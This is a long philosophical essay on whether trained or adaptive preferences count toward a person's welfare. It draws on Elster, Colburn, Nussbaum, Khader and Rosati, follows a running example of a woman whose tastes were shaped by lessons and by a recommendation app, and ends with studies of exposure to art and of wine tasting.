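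Heathwood and Harsanyi disagree about the case in which Mara loves the clips but has soberly decided to stop. Harsanyi takes her considered judgment as her real preference. Heathwood's example is a smoker who spends a month resisting intense cravings because he knows that cigarettes cause cancer. At every moment the smoker does what he most wants, in the behavioural sense, yet he has a miserable month. Heathwood concludes that satisfying the smoker's cool resolve does not in itself benefit him, and that any benefit from quitting comes later. By that reasoning, Mara's resolve counts directly only if an evening without clips has some appeal for her. Heathwood's account describes the smoker's month better, but it gives less weight than Harsanyi's to Mara's own decision about how to spend her time.

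### Preferences that fit a narrow life

Adaptive preferences seem to be a problem for any view that ignores the origin of preferences. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, an Indian woman who hauled bricks at a kiln, where women earned less than men for heavier work. Jayamma didn't complain. If she has come to prefer this life, a theory on which only present preferences count seems to give no one a reason to improve it.

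Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, denies that Jayamma's preferences changed. Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. A person can have such a disposition without yearning for anything. Baber ranks Jayamma's options this way:

1. a better job, without feelings of outrage or frustration
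2. her present job, without those feelings
3. her present job, with them

Because Jayamma can't get a better job, she sensibly settles for the one she has. She would take a better one if someone offered it, so her present preferences already supply the reason to improve her life. Baber reads the fable of the fox and the grapes similarly. The fox stops yearning for grapes he can't reach, but he jumps for them as soon as he can, so he preferred them all along.

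The disagreement depends partly on facts that neither philosopher has. Baber complains that Nussbaum never discussed with Jayamma what she thought her rights were, but Baber's claim that Jayamma would readily take a better job is also an inference. Nussbaum reports that malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh showed no anger about their lack of clean water until a government programme, after which they protested to officials. The protests are consistent with both Nussbaum's view that the programme changed what the women preferred and Baber's view that they learned from it what they could get.

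Baber's analysis suggests testing whether the person takes the better option when it is available. Mara fails this test after her year on the app. Offered a free seat at a pop concert, she stays in with her clips, even though she knows how she came to like them. Her disposition to choose has itself changed, and Baber accepts that some real cases of this kind exist.

Donald Bruckner defends even adaptive preferences, which shift to fit what is available. He argues that many of them are rational and worth pursuing, and he distinguishes these from the bad ones by whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. He admits that his account of reflection needs more work. Someone could endorse circular preferences on reflection, but requiring her to have full information would bring back the difficulties that Sobel and Rosati raised. Dale Dorsey's *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*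 (2018) takes no stand on whether the usual examples are objectionable, but argues that if they are, their being adaptive can't be the reason. This suits the present-preference view, though a critic could still object to the preferences for another reason, such as the injustice that narrowed the person's options.

### Lessons Mara doesn't want

Before the guided year, ten evenings a year at pop concerts are worth 50 to Mara, and ten at quartets are worth 20. If lessons would move her from pop to quartets, the present-preference view seems to imply that they would leave her 30 worse off, even if they were free and she would love quartets by the end.

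For most people, the calculation omits some present preferences. Mara probably already wants to enjoy her evenings ten years from now, however she spends them, and she may be curious about what her friends hear in Haydn. If she learned how much she would enjoy quartets with a trained ear, those preferences could lead her to want the lessons. Harsanyi's lonely man likewise changes his own attitude for the sake of something he already wants.

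Mara might instead have no such wishes. She might know what lessons would do, not care about enjoying quartets and prefer to stay as she is. On this view, lessons would then offer her nothing. That is a tolerable conclusion about a competent adult, and a teacher could still offer lessons. Children are a more serious problem. A six-year-old has few preferences about her adult life, and her schooling will create many of those she later has. If, on this view, schooling benefits her only by serving what she wants at six, the view misses much of what education is for.

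Heathwood's version avoids this problem because it counts the attractions a person will have later as well as those she has now. If Mara would come to love quartets and could hear them, the lessons could benefit her. But Heathwood notes that counting future desires makes a theory vulnerable to Parfit's example of an addict, who gains a newly satisfied desire every morning. His distinction excludes Parfit's drug because the doses don't appeal to the addict, but it wouldn't exclude a drug that made the addict love them.

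### Making people easy to please

*The Desire Machine*, a philosophical manuscript, applies this view to an extreme case in which minor brain surgery makes you want everything that actually happens. You are never frustrated again, but you lose any motivation to change things. If satisfied desires are what make a life go well, you should have the surgery.

Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* presents a similar case against preference utilitarianism, the theory that an action is right if it maximises the satisfaction of everyone's preferences. We can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. A machine could delete all of Mara's unsatisfied preferences and give her very strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, for example, she would strongly prefer that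 it had. Connecting everybody to the machine would maximise total satisfaction, so the theory implies that we should do it.

Banning every deliberate change of preference would go too far. Zinke imagines a teenager, Ann, who longs to be a pop star but sings terribly and wouldn't improve with lessons. It seems right for her parents to interest her in painting or sport instead. In a second case, an older Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains and her partner wants the sea. They can afford only one trip and insist on going together, so a friend who wants both of them satisfied should try to change Ann's mind or her partner's. Zinke thinks such cases arise even when preferences are fully informed, so correcting people's mistakes wouldn't eliminate them.

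One defence appeals to higher-order preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have. Mara doesn't want anyone to rewire her, and the machine would violate that wish. Zinke replies that the machine can change the higher-order preference first, so that she no longer objects when it changes her taste in music. A wish that nobody interfere with *this very wish* would be harder to remove, since changing it would violate it. But it is only one frustrated preference, and enough newly satisfied ones could outweigh it.

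One might instead allow only changes that make a person's desires more coherent with one another. *The Desire Machine* argues that this rule is both too strict and too weak. It is too strict because most adults' desires aren't a coherent extension of what they wanted at five, yet growing up isn't a mistake. It would also rule out giving desires to someone who has none, since that person is already perfectly coherent, even though they would be better off with some. The rule is too weak because, even if it forbids the operation, it doesn't explain why life afterward would be worse.

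Zinke then tries a direct rule: satisfy the preferences people have, and change them only when that is impossible. The rule gives the right answers about Ann and the machine, but Zinke objects that a preference utilitarian has no grounds for adopting it. The natural grounds would be that people should shape their own preferences, or that their autonomy matters, but under preference utilitarianism nothing is good except satisfied preferences.

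This is a sound objection to a theory that maximises the *amount* of satisfaction. Barry's idea was different, and *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (van Weelden 2019) draws a distinction that helps to state it. On one interpretation, the good thing is the combination of Mara wanting a concert and getting it. On the other, the good thing is the concert, the object of her desire. Someone who holds the second interpretation isn't trying to accumulate satisfied desires, so there is less reason to think the machine's output is what she was after.

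The second interpretation isn't enough by itself, because once the machine has run, Mara does want a dinosaur to have died on a Tuesday. Dorsey holds that a person has a reason, for her own good, to do whatever promotes the things she wants independently of doing it. Mara would want a dinosaur to have died on a Tuesday only if she used the machine, so that desire gives her no reason to use it. If we extend the rule to people acting on her behalf, the app's owners can't justify training her by pointing to the pleasure she will take in the clips.

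This is the best reply available to someone who wants to ignore both origin and content, but it has two problems. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman long for a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Giving her the book now seems to benefit her. If so, a hypnotist who supplies both the longing and the book apparently leaves her with a benefit she would otherwise have lacked, and Dorsey has to explain why that benefit gave the hypnotist no reason to supply both. The rule also gives us no grounds to object to the app once the year is over. Mara now wants clips whatever anyone does next, so under the rule her friend should provide them, and the company can truthfully say it is giving her what she wants.

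*The Desire Machine* concludes that desires, like beliefs, can be right or wrong about their objects. A desire is fitting when its object is worth wanting, just as fear is fitting when its object could harm you. Satisfying a desire then adds more to a person's life the more fitting the desire is. Suppose we multiply the strength of each of Mara's preferences by a fittingness between 0 and 1. If clips get 0.3 and pop concerts get 0.8, the weight of her preference for clips falls from 9 to 2.7 and for the concert from 4 to 3.2, so her friend should take her to the concert. *The Desire Machine* acknowledges that this gives up a purely subjective theory of welfare. The standard can vary between creatures, since dog food is a fitting thing for a dog to want and not for its owner, but the view still needs a justification for giving clips 0.3.

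## The view that origin or content decides

Anyone who gives clips a fittingness of 0.3 has to say what is wrong with clips. But a critic of the app may think clips are a good thing to like and still object to how Mara came to like them. Several philosophers have looked for a test that would discount a preference because of its history. Others decided that history wasn't enough and went back to asking what the preference is for.

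### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour grapes*, a chapter of a book first published in 1983, Jon Elster (2016) asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard for social choices when those wants may be "shaped by a process that preempts the choice". His example is the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only present preferences count, the fox loses nothing when someone fences off the vine, because he doesn't want the grapes. But he stopped wanting them because he believed he couldn't have them, so a landowner who justifies the fence by citing the fox's dislike of grapes is relying on an effect of the fence.

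If the fox's preference does change, which Baber doubts, Elster calls the process adaptive preference formation. Colburn (2011) explains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that an adaptive preference comes from a person's belief that some options are closed to her, rather than from the qualities of the options she has. So a preference isn't adaptive just because it appeared after an option went away. If the quartet in Mara's town disbands, she may spend more evenings at pop concerts and come to like pop more because she hears how good the drummer is. That preference isn't adaptive, but it would be if she liked pop more only because the quartet had gone.

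Elster thought that adaptation damages a person's autonomy, or her control over her own desires. He wrote that autonomy is for desires what judgment is for beliefs. A belief is in good order if the person formed it by judging the available evidence well, and he wanted a similar standard for desires. He couldn't find a definition that satisfied him, so he treated autonomy as a "mere residual", counting desires as autonomous if they weren't shaped by any of a short list of faulty processes. Colburn objects that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can say why adaptation belongs on the list. A list also gives us no guidance about a process that nobody has considered yet, such as a year of watching clips picked by software.

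### Planning and learning

Elster didn't think every accommodation to one's limits was bad. In what he calls character planning, a person recognises that some options are closed and deliberately shapes her wants into ones she can satisfy. One of his chapter's epigraphs is the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for the serenity to accept what we can't change. Another, from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, is that the fox's attitude would be good Buddhism if it didn't rest on an illusion about the grapes. A fox without that illusion would admit that the grapes are probably sweet and try to change his desire for them.

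Elster notes that adaptation usually makes a person think less of what she can't have, while planning makes her think more of what she can have. Adaptation also tends to go further than it needs to. Suppose Mara, after her guided year, moves to a town with no quartets. She values quartets at 9 and pop concerts at 4. To stop missing quartets, she only needs to value them at 4, but adaptation might lower that to 1. If she plans instead, she could read about pop and go to concerts with people who know it well, until she values a pop concert at 8. She would enjoy her evenings more, and she would still go to hear a quartet if one came to town.

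Colburn treats these contrasts as descriptions of how the two processes usually go, not as what makes one better than the other. This seems right, since planning can also work by lowering one's opinion of something, as when someone getting over a former partner deliberately lists that partner's faults.

Elster separately distinguishes adaptation from learning from experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, he treats adaptation as an unconscious way of avoiding the discomfort of wanting what one can't have. He also appeals to reversibility. If a preference merely follows a person's options, it should change back when the old options return. The fox, for example, would presumably want the grapes again if someone lowered the vine. But if a person learned something by trying both alternatives, the lesson should stay with her.

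We could try this on Mara by taking away the app for a year and sending her to concerts. If her values went back to 5 for pop and 2 for clips, her liking for clips would look like a habit that depended on having them available. If she still ranked clips first, she might have learned something about them. But the result could mislead us either way. Listening to quartets is a skill that fades with disuse, so a year without them might return Mara to her old ranking even if her teacher had taught her a great deal. A change can also last without coming from learning. For example, loud concerts may damage a person's hearing and leave her disliking music for the rest of her life.

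Neither of Mara's years is a clear case of adaptation. The concert hall stayed open, and she didn't turn to quartets or clips out of a belief that pop was out of reach. A critic who objects to the app because of how it trained her needs a test that covers more than cases like the fox's, who stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't reach them.

### Three ways to separate adaptation from planning

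Adaptation and planning both change a person's preferences to suit her limits. If only one of them is bad, some difference between them has to explain why. Colburn finds three possible explanations in Elster and rejects each.

Elster writes that adaptation is a "purely causal process", whereas a person engineers her own character. Colburn replies that planning is causal too. When Mara decides to get more out of pop and succeeds, her decision helps cause her new taste. Elster would have to claim that planners escape physical determinism, and he gives no argument for that.

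He also writes that adaptation happens behind a person's back, so perhaps the trouble is that it is unconscious. But people rarely make themselves hungry or sleepy on purpose. If every preference that arose unconsciously were defective, almost every wish to eat or sleep would be a failure of autonomy. So would much of Mara's guided year, since she could hardly have noticed each small change in how a cello sounded to her.

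Colburn takes more seriously Elster's suggestion that drives shape adaptive preferences, while higher-order preferences shape planned ones. This distinction differs from the one between unconscious and conscious change, because a drive can also cause a conscious change. Colburn imagines someone whose constant hunger leads her to consciously train herself to like cheap food so that she can eat more of it.

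The suggestion also fits Gerald Dworkin's well-known theory of autonomy. He defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's ordinary preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones. Using this definition, Elster could say that an adaptive preference is one the person would reject if she reflected on it. Mara's taste for clips would then be defective if and only if she wished she didn't have it.

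Colburn mentions Gary Watson and Irving Thalberg's complaint that such theories never make clear what it is to identify with a preference. He relies more on a case that Marilyn Friedman described in 1986. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She strongly wants to leave the dishes unwashed, but she also has a strong higher-order preference to be free of such rebellious wishes. On Dworkin's theory, she becomes more autonomous by siding with her wish to be obedient and getting rid of her wish to leave the dishes. Friedman thinks she may well become more autonomous by siding with the rebellious wish instead.

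The case shows that a higher-order preference can't always settle whether a person's other preferences are her own, because the same training may have produced both. The higher-order preference may even lead the woman to suppress her dislike of the dishes without noticing. Training could also produce both kinds of preference in Mara. Her teacher might leave her with a liking for quartets and a belief that serious people like them, which makes her glad of her new taste. On the app, she might pick up both a liking for clips and the idea that only snobs look down on them.

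### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn himself argues that adaptation involves *covert influence*, meaning that the preference has an explanation that the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox can't keep thinking the grapes are sour once he recognises that he thinks so only because they are out of reach. Character planning doesn't depend on such ignorance. A woman who set out to enjoy pop because her town has no quartets can keep that reason in mind and still enjoy the concert. Colburn thinks covert influence undermines autonomy because it makes a preference less the person's own decision.

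Not all unconscious influence is covert in this sense. Learning how the body produces hunger, for example, doesn't make someone less hungry. Colburn takes a clearer case of covert influence from Roger Crisp's work on persuasive advertising. Suppose an advertisement links a car to a buyer's unspoken wish for power, and it can work only while he doesn't notice the link, because he would find it ridiculous. Bruckner denies that even this makes the resulting preference defective, but the test for covertness is at least definite enough to apply.

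Mara's teacher mostly influences her openly. When she tells Mara to listen for the viola, Mara can know exactly why and still hear it. But Mara may also like quartets partly because her teacher is so pleased when she does, and partly because she has heard the same dozen works many times, and these influences are less straightforward. If she would stop liking quartets once she noticed either one, her preference depends on a covert influence.

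For the app year, the result depends on what we imagine Mara knowing, and when. If she had understood on the first evening that the app would repeat its clips until she liked them, she might have deleted it and never acquired the taste. That knowledge would have kept her from watching without stopping repetition from working on someone who watched. If people who know about the repetition still come to like the clips, the influence isn't covert in Colburn's sense, even if the company didn't disclose it.

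In the hard case, Mara knows how the app trained her, thinks it over and still wants the clips. Her preference no longer depends on her ignorance, so Colburn's test gives no reason to discount it. The test does exclude a taste that would vanish if she understood where it came from, but Harsanyi's theory already excludes that taste, because it goes by what she would want if she had that information. For Mara, then, Colburn's test excludes much the same preferences as Harsanyi's theory, though it sounds stricter. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for a preference to be one's own, and he leaves open whether it is enough.

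A stricter critic could ask whether Mara would have agreed to the training if someone had described it to her beforehand. This test leaves the decision to her earlier self, who valued clips at 2, and it would also count against much schooling.

### Asking for hidden training

In a note to *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn discusses a referee's case that complicates the test. A person tries to change her own preferences openly and fails. She then goes to an expert in covert preference change, hoping that his methods work. Colburn says that the person's decision to undergo the process is what matters, and that this decision is not covert even if the means are.

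This is a sensible answer. Suppose Mara asks a friend to get her to like quartets by whatever tricks he can think of, without telling her what they are. He plays Haydn softly whenever she is having a good time, and a year later she loves Haydn. She doesn't know how he did it, but she knows she has the taste because she asked for it, and knowing this doesn't undermine the taste.

The answer works only if she chose the change that took place. If the friend used the year to give her a taste for his brother's compositions, her request wouldn't cover that. Similarly, when Mara installed the app, she may have accepted terms saying that it would learn what she liked. She agreed to let it find clips that suited her, but not to let it change her tastes. Most real requests neither clearly cover the resulting change nor clearly exclude it. A new student who asks a teacher to "open up classical music"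 for her doesn't yet know enough to say which tastes she is asking for.

### When nothing is hidden

In another note, Colburn mentions the philosopher David Zimmerman's worry that a person whose options have become very narrow may consciously try to get rid of the desires that make her unhappy. Imagine a maid who wants to be a nurse, sees that she has no chance, and over some years talks herself out of wanting it. She hides nothing from herself. She fits Elster's description of a character planner, and her new preference passes Colburn's test. Yet it would be odd to give her employers credit for her contentment. If only her present preferences count, her situation now suits her, so we can't say that the fault lies in her situation rather than in her preference.

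Friedman's obedient wife could be in much the same position if she learned exactly how her parents and her church taught her to want to obey, and still wanted to. Thomas Hill described a similar woman, the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites his guests and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. On Harry Frankfurt's account of autonomy, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it. As Andrea Westlund points out, Hill's character shows no ambivalence about her role, so her deference seems to qualify. Susan Babbitt disagrees, arguing that servility has become so habitual in this woman that she lacks the kind of self to which the idea of autonomy applies.

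In a 2005 article, Anita Superson used the problem to criticize theories of informed desire, which require a person to have full information and a sound mind. She argues that a wife's slavish desires can meet both conditions. The Deferential Wife may know what other women's marriages are like, what she could earn and how her upbringing shaped her. But she can't learn from these facts alone that her interests matter as much as her husband's, because that is a judgment of value.

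Superson therefore adds a condition taken from Kant, asking what desires a person could rationally adopt if she appreciated her own equal worth. This handles the case of the wife, but it also changes what kind of theory this is. Informed preferences were attractive partly because the theorist supplied only facts and left the values to the person, whereas Superson also supplies a value. Few people would reject this modest value, and Harsanyi might have accepted it in ethics, but a person can sincerely deny that she herself has equal worth.

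Feminist philosophers call wants of this sort "deformed desires". Ann Cudd says that oppressed people come to desire what oppresses them, and turn away from goods and even needs that they would otherwise want. Paul Benson gives the more ordinary example of an eighteen-year-old student who does well in her studies and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have the right look. She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, cosmetics and figure. Her case is closer to Mara's than the two wives' are, because an industry taught her the standard and profits when she tries to meet it. But her preference goes with a low opinion of herself, whereas Mara can love clips and still think well of herself, so Superson's condition would give us a reason to discount the student's preference but not Mara's.

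People who accept such examples still disagree about what follows. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, observes that when a woman endorses wifely submission on reflection, some philosophers conclude that traditional lives can be autonomous, while others think that any theory with that consequence must be wrong. Friedman herself later defended an account on which autonomy depends on whether a person has reflected critically, whatever she ends up wanting. She allows that a woman who prefers to stay in an abusive relationship could have reflected enough for the preference to be autonomous. Intuitions about the cases won't settle this dispute, because people disagree about the intuitions themselves.

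### Judging a preference by the life it fits

Martha Nussbaum judges such preferences by their content. She describes Vasanti, an Indian woman whose husband beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also "part of women's lot in life", something that came with leaving her own family for her husband's. Nussbaum attributes attitudes of this kind to lifelong habituation, so Vasanti, unlike the fox who first wanted the grapes, may never have given up a preference for something better. A test based on what changed an earlier preference would detect nothing in a person who never had one.

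Nussbaum's alternative is a list of central capabilities that everyone should have, whatever they have learned to expect. The list includes bodily health, bodily integrity, the use of one's senses and imagination, friendship, play, and some control over one's surroundings. If Vasanti has come to accept beatings, she still has a claim to bodily integrity. Nussbaum can reach this conclusion without working out what Vasanti would have wanted if she had grown up elsewhere.

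Serene Khader combines content with origin. In her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she treats a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing;
2. it formed under conditions that don't favour flourishing;
3. she might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and had better conditions.

The third condition resembles Elster's appeal to reversibility, but Elster wanted a sign of how the preference arose, while Khader wants some reason to believe that the woman herself would come to agree that the preference was bad for her. Each condition also excludes cases that the others would allow. Someone who fasts for her religion in a comfortable home may go without food that her body needs, but her preference didn't form in bad conditions, so it fails the second condition. A slum child's love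 of football did form in bad conditions, but it does him no harm, so it fails the first.

By these standards, neither of Mara's trained preferences looks bad. Basic flourishing doesn't require quartets, and an evening of clips doesn't threaten it. If she watched clips until three every morning, lost her job and stopped seeing her friends, Khader's first condition would apply, but it would apply equally if listening to quartets had the same effects. Nussbaum's list doesn't separate the two preferences on an ordinary evening either, since quartets and clips can both count as play. A quartet may give the imagination more to do, but the list sets a minimum that everyone should reach and doesn't rank the ways of living above it.

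That restraint is deliberate, because a list that nearly everyone could accept has to be short and general. Saying that clips deserve 0.3 and pop concerts 0.8 requires a much more detailed account of what is worth wanting, and far fewer people would agree on one. Tests of content are therefore most convincing when a preference leaves a person hungry, beaten or servile, and least convincing about matters of taste.

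### How parents train preferences

Nussbaum and Khader start with an adult whose preferences have already formed. Rosati (2006), in *Preference-Formation and Personal Good*, starts with the purpose those preferences have to serve. A person can't satisfy all her desires, because she has limited money and a single life, in which some things become impossible as she ages. She therefore has to choose among her desires and put them in order. Rosati describes the goal as a coherent, stable and attractive ordering of aims, which amounts to the person's conception of her own good.

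A child can't begin this alone, so parents have to shape her preferences before she can judge them. The present-preference view had trouble with childhood, but Rosati has a standard for it. Good parents aim to raise someone who is happy and autonomous. They shape her preferences in keeping with norms such as consistency and responsiveness to information, since doing otherwise would defeat that aim. They also give her a sense of her own worth, which Rosati distinguishes from self-esteem because self-esteem depends on a person's merits. A girl can know that she is bad at the violin and still take it for granted that her life matters. Rosati thinks that without this sense of worth, she wouldn't see any reason to do anything for her own sake.

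This account helps explain what went wrong for the wife in Friedman's example. Her parents shaped her preferences, as all parents do, but they taught her to treat her own wishes as faults. They would have failed by Rosati's standard even if she had grown up perfectly content. The standard doesn't require us to find a moment when someone deceived her or to say that washing dishes is worthless.

Applied loosely to adults, it also suggests a difference between Mara's two years. A good teacher pays attention to whether quartets suit Mara and leaves her better able to decide how to spend her evenings. If the company adjusts the app only to keep her watching, nobody is considering whether clips suit her. This seems to me a fair criticism of the company, but a weaker reason to discount her preference. A devoted father can pass on a ruinous love of gambling, and a shop owner who cares only about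 selling pianos may introduce a child to something she loves for life. Rosati also doesn't offer good formation as a complete test of what benefits a person. She holds that someone's good "does not consist merely in satisfaction of well-formed and well-ordered preferences", though preferences may help determine it.

### The charge of paternalism

Tests of content appear to impose an outsider's values on competent adults, which Harsanyi refused to do. Feminists have made some of the sharpest versions of this complaint. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that seclusion restricts their education and movement and makes them dependent on men, but they also say that veiling marks their modesty and their standing above other Muslim women. Khader reports that they depend partly on income from a shrine that attracts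 people because of the women's visible purity. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". An outsider who explained their veiling as a deformed preference would overlook how it helps them earn a living.

Narayan proposes a much less demanding test, on which a choice is autonomous if the person is a normal adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment and nobody has literally coerced her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this may suit a theory of when the state can interfere, but objects that it overlooks subtler effects of oppression on a person's capacities. The test also can't distinguish cultivated preferences from distorted ones, since Mara would pass after either year.

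Khader gives three reasons to be wary of *hard paternalism*, which places heavy burdens on what a person has chosen. First, it can make oppression worse. Restrictions on beauty practices might reduce sexism for some women while depriving disabled women of a way to resist being seen as sexless. Such restrictions might also reinforce the idea that women need someone else to decide for them. Second, hard paternalism can leave people worse off, as closing the shrine would. Third, it ignores information, because people who resist a reform are often right about what it would do to them. Some feminists disagree, including Clare Chambers, who supports a ban on breast implants.

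Khader argues against theories that make decent social conditions part of the definition of autonomy. On Natalie Stoljar's recent account, for example, an autonomous person must be able to defy oppressive norms without loss. Hardly any oppressed person can do that, so if we protect only autonomous choices from interference, we protect the choices of oppressed people least. A test of origin carries the same risk. If growing up with few options were enough to discredit a preference, officials could ignore the preferences of the poor more easily than those of the rich.

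The best reply is that we can judge a preference bad for a person without judging her unfit to run her own life. Khader can do this because, on her account, people can hold adaptive preferences autonomously. The judgment then gives us a reason to talk to the woman and improve her options, not to overrule her. Nussbaum similarly wants people to have capabilities but leaves it to them whether to use them, so a person with plenty of food remains free to fast.

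This reply works well when we can add options without taking any away, but less well when somebody has to choose which preference to serve. If villagers ask an aid agency to repair their temple and the agency can afford either the repair or a clean well, digging the well coerces nobody, but it still puts the agency's judgment ahead of theirs.

Mara's friend faces a small version of the same choice. If he judges her taste for clips distorted, he may spend his money on a concert ticket instead, but he has no right to take away her phone. Khader's point about information also applies to him, so he should ask Mara what she gets from the clips before he decides. She may tell him that she watches them every night with her sister, who lives abroad.

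## What experiments show about trained taste

Mara can tell her friend that she watches clips with her sister, but she probably can't tell him how much of her liking comes from having seen them so often. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, even if they learn nothing about them and don't remember the earlier exposures. If this "mere exposure effect" explains Mara's new love of quartets, her teacher hasn't informed her of anything. If training instead helps people perceive quality, it should make them like good things more and bad things less.

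### Familiar Impressionists

Cutting (2003), a psychologist at Cornell University, paired each of 66 pictures that the painter Gustave Caillebotte had collected with another by the same artist, similar in style, date and subject. He and an assistant searched the university's libraries for twenty months and found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books. He used these counts to estimate how likely an ordinary person was to have seen each picture.

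Cutting showed 166 students pairs of pictures, for about eight seconds each, and asked which picture in each pair they liked better. They chose the more common one 59% of the time, though they claimed to recognise fewer than 3% of the pictures. We would expect this result if exposure creates liking, but also if publishers print the better pictures more often and students can see which those are.

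Students who had taken an art history course chose the common picture 59% of the time, the same rate as those who hadn't. If courses help students recognise better pictures and publishers favour those pictures, the first group should have chosen the common ones more often. But only 27 students had taken a course, too few to reveal a small difference. Cutting also tested 63 children aged six to nine, who chose the common picture 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. He attributes this to their lack of exposure to art, but their lack of training in how to look at it could also explain the result.

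His last study is better evidence because he controlled the exposure himself. At the start of each of 21 lectures, he showed a dozen or so pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. By the end of the course he had shown the rarer picture of each pair four times and the common one once, a difference of about six seconds. When 116 students then chose between them, they picked the common picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in a class two years earlier.

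Cutting proposes that exposure accounts for the preferences of both classes. Some of his colleagues had suggested that viewers simply choose the better picture, but he writes, "I don't believe this for a moment." The lecture experiment shows that something other than quality affects choices. But both pictures in each pair were by the same admired painter, so they may have been about equally good. Exposure could affect which of two good pictures people prefer without being able to make anyone like a bad one.

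### Exposure to bad paintings

In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) tested how repeated exposure affected students' liking for landscapes by the American painter Thomas Kinkade, whose work they and many critics considered bad, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. If exposure increases liking regardless of quality, the students should come to like both painters' work more. If exposure helps people see quality, they should come to like Kinkade's work less, and Millais's more or at least no less.

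According to the press release *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw 60 pictures, 48 by Kinkade and 12 by Millais, during seven weeks of classes. They saw half of each painter's pictures four times as often as the other half, then rated how much they liked each one on a ten-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it.

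The result for Millais is less clear. The Tennessee release reports no significant change. But in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, says students liked Millais more after exposure. Both could be right if the rise was too small to distinguish from chance, but a rise that small would be weak evidence that looking reveals merit.

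The fall in ratings for Kinkade is also hard to interpret. In early figures from the study, the Kinkades that students saw repeatedly averaged 4.75, against 5.74 in a comparison group that hadn't seen them. The Kinkades that students saw only once averaged 5.1, against 5.9 in the comparison group. The gap was therefore 0.8 points for pictures seen once and about 1.0 for pictures seen repeatedly, and only the difference of 0.2 can come from repeating a particular picture. The rest might come from seeing dozens of other Kinkades, or from a difference between the two groups of students, since the comparison group was a philosophy class.

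Boredom could also have lowered the ratings. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* describes a 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves, in which liking rose with exposure and then declined. The class saw four times as many Kinkade slides as Millais slides, so students may have tired of Kinkade's style without noticing anything wrong with it.

It's also possible that exposure strengthens whatever reaction people start with. Cutting cites a 1972 experiment by Philip Brickman and colleagues, in which exposure to abstract paintings raised or lowered liking depending on whether the viewer's first response was favourable. This explanation fits Kinkade less well, because students probably didn't start out disliking him. The comparison group rated him slightly above the middle of the scale.

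*How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013), a blog post about the study, proposes as a rough test of quality that repeated exposure should make people like bad art less. It also describes how the researchers chose Armen Eloyan's paintings as examples of bad art for a later experiment, then dropped them because they came to like them more. If experimenters drop bad paintings that become likeable, they can't use the remaining ones to show that exposure makes people like bad paintings less. The Kinkade result is still a good reason to doubt that exposure always increases liking, but it isn't yet good evidence that untaught viewers learn to see quality just by looking.

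### Trained and untrained wine drinkers

None of these students received lessons about the pictures, so the experiments concern exposure more than training. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) compared people who had some wine training, such as a sommelier course, with people who had none. Across 17 tastings in the United States, 506 volunteers gave 6,175 ratings, from 1 ("Bad") to 4 ("Great"), to 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. About 12% of the volunteers had training. Neither the volunteers nor the people pouring knew which wine was which.

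If training helps people perceive quality, and price is a rough guide to quality, trained drinkers should prefer expensive wines more than untrained drinkers do. If training only makes people like what they have drunk often, they should prefer whatever their courses served, which may or may not be expensive. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a line to each group's ratings:

$$\text{untrained: } 2.337 - 0.048\,\ln(\text{price}) \qquad \text{trained: } 1.889 + 0.090\,\ln(\text{price})$$

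| Price of bottle | Predicted rating, untrained | Predicted rating, trained |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2.23 | 2.10 |
| $26 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| $100 | 2.12 | 2.30 |

The difference between the two slopes is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). The evidence that trained drinkers prefer expensive wine is weaker, since the upward slope of their line is significant only at the 10% level. Both effects are small, and price and training together explain about 0.5% of the variation in ratings.

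The lines cross at about $26, and roughly 90% of the ratings were for wines costing $15 or less. Trained drinkers therefore gave lower ratings across most of the price range. They may have enjoyed ordinary wine less, as Mara enjoyed pop less after her lessons, or they may only have had a stricter standard for "Good".

Goldstein and colleagues ask whether the difference between trained and untrained tasters is an acquired taste or an innate ability that leads people to sign up for wine training. They can't tell which. To find out, an experiment would have to assign beginners to a course at random and test them before and after.

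Price is also an imperfect measure of quality. Goldstein and colleagues cite research showing that the critic Robert Parker's ratings raise the price of Bordeaux. If courses teach students to like what critics like, and critics help set prices, trained drinkers will tend to prefer expensive wines whether or not the wines are better.

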